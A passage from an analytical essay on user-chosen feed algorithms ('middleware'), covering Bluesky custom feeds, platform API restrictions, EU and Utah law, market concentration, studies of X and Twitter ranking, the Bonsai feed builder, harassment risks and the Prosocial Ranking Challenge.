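Readers' own privacy has become a concern instead. The tool developer who described Discover's advantage did not want Bluesky to share more interaction data, and would have preferred that nobody collected it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bluesky compromise by giving creators anonymous totals, such as how many people clicked a post and how many scrolled past. These totals would help someone improve a gardening feed for its readers as a group, but would help less with personalised feeds, which require data on what each reader did.

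### The large platforms

Outsiders have less access to some of the large platforms than they did when Keller wrote. In 2023 X and Reddit ended free access to their APIs. Singh cites Block Party, a tool that protected people from harassment on X and went on indefinite hiatus after X began charging. Browser extensions can still rearrange the posts a platform sends.

Some platforms have added their own controls. Meta's Threads lets people build feeds from keywords and chosen profiles and pin up to 128 of these feeds, as EMARKETER's *Threads launches custom feeds, seeking boost amid Bluesky gains* reports. They resemble Bluesky's keyword feeds, but Threads still has a default "For You" feed ranked by Meta. Legal pressure has also had some effect. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, note that Meta had long argued that making its apps meaningfully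 safer would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when nearly all the state attorneys general challenged it. Such settings give some users more say, but the company still decides which settings exist.

The two laws most often discussed in this debate do not clearly require platforms to accept outside ranking. Hogg and colleagues expected the EU's Digital Markets Act to encourage middleware through its rules on portability and interoperability. But the act, as adopted in 2022, requires interoperability between messaging services such as WhatsApp, not between social feeds. Its portability rule lets users continuously share their own data with another company. A middleware firm could use that data to learn from a user's likes, but it would still lack the friends' posts it was supposed to rank.

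Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025 with a start date of July 2026, goes further. It requires social media companies to let users take their data and connections to other services, and to provide an open interface for exchanging them. This should make it easier to leave Facebook or to follow people there from another service, but it does not let users stay on Facebook and replace its ranking.

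### Would the market concentrate again?

Singh argues that a free market in middleware would not stay diverse for long, even if the platforms opened up. Supporters of web browsers, search engines and social media once expected those markets to stay decentralised too. Middleware firms with more data would make better recommendations and attract more users, and people tired of choosing would settle for a familiar or default provider. Competition might also push firms to collect more data and make their feeds more addictive.

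She proposes three remedies. Regulators should make platforms give every middleware provider API access on the same terms. They should also bar platforms from offering their own recommendation algorithms, because a company that controls the posts will always be tempted to favour its own ranking. Because some concentration may happen anyway, the law should also strengthen the position of those whom concentration would hurt, through data protection for users and collective bargaining for publishers and advertisers.

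Bluesky offers some support for Singh's prediction. Likes cluster on very few feeds, and SkyFeed hosted 85% of feeds in 2024. Since then, SkyFeed has struggled and Flipboard has bought Graze. Singh also expected competing providers to reveal more about their algorithms to stand out, but Zhou and colleagues found that most feeds disclose nothing about their logic beyond a description.

The best reply is that concentration does less harm when people can leave easily. Just Security's *Enabling a Thriving Middleware Market* (2025) describes two routes to middleware. One is an open network, where the access Singh wants is built in. For You, which a hobbyist runs on a gaming PC, overtook every older custom feed on Bluesky, and two open-source projects have already drawn on its approach. Readers can switch feeds freely, and feed creators can change hosts, as one in the University of Washington study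 did by moving from SkyFeed to Graze. Barring Bluesky from running Discover would also force newcomers who have never heard of custom feeds to choose one before they saw anything.

That reply assumes that people notice when they have a reason to leave. One feed creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and quietly use it to push an agenda, much as the Stanford group had feared a new owner might do with Facebook. The reply is also much weaker for Facebook and X, where a rival can't access the posts. Singh's case for mandatory access is strongest there, but granting that access would raise Keller's question about the cousin's photographs again.

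## Does choosing the algorithm align feeds better than values set by the platform?

Outsiders can build feeds on Bluesky, and a few of those feeds have attracted many readers. That does not show whether they suit people better than a well-designed platform feed would. Supporters of choice expect that they will, and their argument has four steps:

1. People want different things from a feed, and their values often conflict.
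2. A platform with one algorithm has to favour some of these values over others. Singh gives accuracy, privacy, inclusiveness and equity as examples, and argues that a single set of priorities leaves users with no meaningful control over the trade-offs.
3. The platform is badly placed to choose. It does not know what each user values, and it has no legitimate authority to decide for them.
4. Providers that users can easily leave have a reason to serve them well.

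The argument about authority is moral, so it would hold even if choice improved nobody's feed. People are entitled to choose their own newspaper, even if they choose a bad one. But the claims about what platforms know and how providers will behave are predictions that could be wrong.

X's ranking seems to conflict with its users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recorded the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, and compared these labels with the values each person said they held. On a scale from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), the match was 0.30 for posts from accounts that people followed. It was −0.15 for the values that X's algorithm promoted, so X tended to boost posts expressing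 values that mattered less to the reader. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

This result favours choice, because people had picked the accounts themselves, while X did the ranking. But it also suggests that X could improve the feed for everyone on its own, by giving replies less weight. The posts people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, while the posts they replied to did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. Twitter's published code nevertheless gave replies far more weight than likes. The evidence on replies is thin, though, since they made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, and Epstein and colleagues say that their explanation still needs a causal test.

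### The case for better platform-set values

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes how a platform could rank for something other than engagement. Its co-authors came from universities, the BBC and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. A platform can, for instance, survey a small sample of users about their experience, train a model to predict how everyone else would answer, and rank posts partly by those predictions, as some companies already do. This lets the platform learn something about what people value even if they never open a settings page.

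Most people will never choose their own feed algorithm. Stray and colleagues report that at most a few percent of people ever use most recommender controls, and they expect the majority to keep the default. As a hypothetical example, suppose 3 out of 100 users switch to an outside feed that improves their experience by 10 points each, while a better default would improve all 100 users' experience by 1 point each. The outside feed would add 30 points in total, and the better default would add 100.

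Choice can also harm the person choosing. Stray and colleagues ask whether a system should show dieting videos to someone who wants them but appears to have an eating disorder. A platform could withhold the videos, but it would first have to infer an illness from private behaviour. In an open market, some provider would probably supply them.

Deciding which values to build in is difficult. Stray and colleagues compiled their list from earlier work and refined it with about 40 people from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. That is reasonable for a research paper, but it would give a platform little authority to rank posts for billions of people, and they acknowledge that there is no widely agreed process for setting priorities. A platform also has to want to make the change. Comparisons between platform-set values and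 user choice are unfair when they set an ideal version of one against a flawed version of the other, such as an ideal market for algorithms against X.

### Do people choose, and choose well?

Language models have made it easier for users to specify the feed they want. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested *Bonsai*, a system developed at Princeton that lets Bluesky users describe a feed in ordinary language. A model turns the description into an editable list of sources and preferences, then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those preferences. The user also decides how to balance relevance, recency and popularity. In summer 2025, 15 people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds.

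The feeds mostly matched what people asked for. Annotators compared posts from 14 feeds with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and 7% should have been excluded. One participant could finally read researchers' posts about their work without their posts about politics. Another was glad to like or repost something without worrying that it would change the feed.

The effort discouraged many participants. One who wanted more control without much work said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." Four participants kept refining their feeds and thought it worthwhile. Five made few edits and stopped once their feed was good enough. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up or built a different one that worked better.

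Some participants couldn't say what they wanted. One struggled to define a kind of promotional post that wasn't quite an advertisement, and another couldn't describe their own sense of humour. Others knew what they wanted but disliked writing it down. One wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to ask because the people living through it couldn't ignore it. Writing instructions seems to have made these users examine their preferences, which scrolling rarely does, though they weren't always happy with what they found.

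Fourteen of the 15 participants were academics, and all of them had volunteered to try a feed-building tool. Most people would probably put in less work than they did.

Bonsai's users judged their own feeds, so the study provides little evidence about how those feeds compared with engagement ranking. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made a more direct comparison. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

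The tweets ranked by Twitter's algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 each. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, by 0.06, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones, by 0.18.

Next, Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. Each tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user wanted less like it, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's feed. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and users saw fewer tweets from their opponents.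 The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made users feel about either side.

This small simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, roughly half of them picked by Twitter's algorithm, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. A quick survey answer is also a weak test of what someone endorses on reflection. Still, the study gives some reason to expect that people who choose their feeds will be more satisfied with them and hear less from people they disagree with.

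### Echo chambers and harm to other people

Hogg and colleagues, who support middleware, list polarisation, echo chambers, harassment and fragmented norms among its risks. Echo chambers are not inevitable, since several Bonsai users asked for unfamiliar sources and one was pleased to get articles from newspapers they did not usually follow. But being able to choose gives people no reason to seek out opposing views they don't want. A feed can match its user's considered wishes perfectly and still give them a distorted picture of other people.

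Harassment is a harder problem because the victim is often not the person choosing the feed. Suppose a stranger posts the home address of Maya, the gardener, with a false accusation against her. Her labeler marks the post as harassment and her app hides it, but people who don't use that labeler can still read the post, believe it and turn up at her door. Because she doesn't see the post, Maya may not learn that she is in danger. To protect her, someone has to limit what other people see, whatever feeds they have chosen.

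According to Fukuyama, three responses to his 2021 essay in the Journal of Democracy all argued that middleware would not curb toxic content and might make it worse. He replied that free speech includes the right to say false and hateful things, so neither governments nor companies should try to eliminate such speech. His aim was still to reduce the platforms' power over speech.

Fukuyama conceded part of the prediction that October, at the event Hendrix transcribed. He said that a "MAGA" provider amplifying everything Donald Trump said would inevitably appear if middleware became profitable, and that middleware "will reinforce the filter bubbles". His reply suggests that this is still better than the present arrangement, presumably because a partisan provider reaches people who signed up for it, while a platform can push a conspiracy theory to millions who didn't ask for it. That is plausible,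 but nobody can test it at Facebook's scale until Facebook opens to middleware.

The reply works better against some of the critics than others:

- **Robert Faris and Joan Donovan** accused Fukuyama of dismissing people who exploit open forums to manipulate debate and who use harassment and threats to drive out marginalised groups. He answered that he considered this the central threat to American democracy, but that technology was not its only source. He also expected platforms to keep removing criminal incitement. That leaves abuse that is legal but still drives people away, which is itself a loss of free speech, and Maya's case suggests that filters alone would not prevent it.
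- **Nathalie Maréchal** blamed the business model, in which companies collect data on people's behaviour and sell the ability to influence it, and she proposed privacy law as a remedy. Fukuyama called this "a bit orthogonal" to the problem of political power. He was right about power, but her objection matters more for misalignment. The share of advertising revenue that he wanted for middleware firms could give them the same reason to maximise engagement. Maréchal did not reject middleware, and at the October event she was fairly convinced that it was a good idea.
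- **Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan** wanted to stamp out hate speech even on small platforms. Fukuyama could not see how this was remotely consistent with the First Amendment. That is a strong answer to a proposed American law. But the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies, so his objection to platforms removing hate speech themselves rests on his argument about concentrated power. Even he was happy when Twitter and Facebook removed Trump after the attack on the Capitol, although the power they had used troubled him.

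Fukuyama's replies are mostly about legitimacy. They give good reasons to let people choose feeds that others find objectionable, but little reason to expect that this would make public debate less hostile.

### What bridging can do, and whether people would choose it

The best evidence that ranking can reduce hostility comes from an experiment in which users did not choose their algorithm. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. They randomly assigned 9,386 users to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives:

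| Alternative | What it did |
|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of liberals and conservatives |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political or social issues with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats |
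| Add News | Inserted news on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible and politically varied sources |

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by roughly 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change reversed about two and a half years of growth. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own.

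The effect is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes, so one result at this level of significance could easily be due to chance. However, all five alternatives had effects in the same direction, and an earlier ten-day experiment on X by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues found a similar reduction of 2.1 points. The extension worked only on desktop computers, although people mostly use social media on their phones. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence showed no detectable change.

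Overall, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News had the largest effect on hostility (0.044) but also produced the largest drop in reported experience (0.068). People with a choice might well drop a feed like that, though a platform could keep it in place for the sake of public debate. The version that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones looks more promising, because it reduced hostility by 0.042 without a significant fall in reported experience. People also kept using the platforms. Across all five alternatives, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by 19 seconds on X.

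Stray's MySky feed is close to that version. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), from the newsletter Tech and Social Cohesion, explains that MySky's constructiveness score builds on Google classifiers from the same family that the experiment used. It presents the feed as a way to serve what people "want to want". The phrase is Ravi Iyer's, and he notes that people often ask for more informative posts even when their clicks suggest otherwise. MySky already has tens of thousands of readers, so some people will choose a bridging feed, but they may not be the people whose hostility most needs reducing.

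A voluntary feed also lacks a benefit that Stray and colleagues expect from a platform-wide change. If Facebook rewarded constructive posts for everyone, politicians and journalists might start writing more of them. A feed as small as MySky gives them little reason to change what they write.

### A good default that users can change

Many of these problems look easier to solve if a feed starts with a good default that users can change, as MySky does. People who never open the settings still get some protection from engagement ranking, and people who disagree with the MySky team's values can reduce those values' influence on their feed.

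Milli and colleagues tried another way to combine the two approaches in a variation on their simulation. They still ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, but broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards the other political side, so the designers' values mattered only where users had expressed no preference between two tweets. This ranking greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

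The argument about authority still applies, because someone has to pick the default. How much that matters depends on how many people change it. No figure for MySky seems to be public. If almost nobody moves the sliders, the feed mainly reflects the values of Stray's team, much as Facebook's reflects Meta's, except that MySky's users had to opt in and can easily leave. If many people turn constructiveness down, that would be evidence that they don't want a bridging feed.

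The controls also have to work. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes an experiment in which people were more satisfied with a system that gave them controls, even though the controls had random effects. The paper suggests immediately showing users which posts a new setting would add or remove, so they can tell whether they are getting what they asked for.

Even working feed controls would not help Maya with the post that gives her address. Bluesky would have to remove it for everyone who uses its app, including people whose chosen feeds would otherwise show it.
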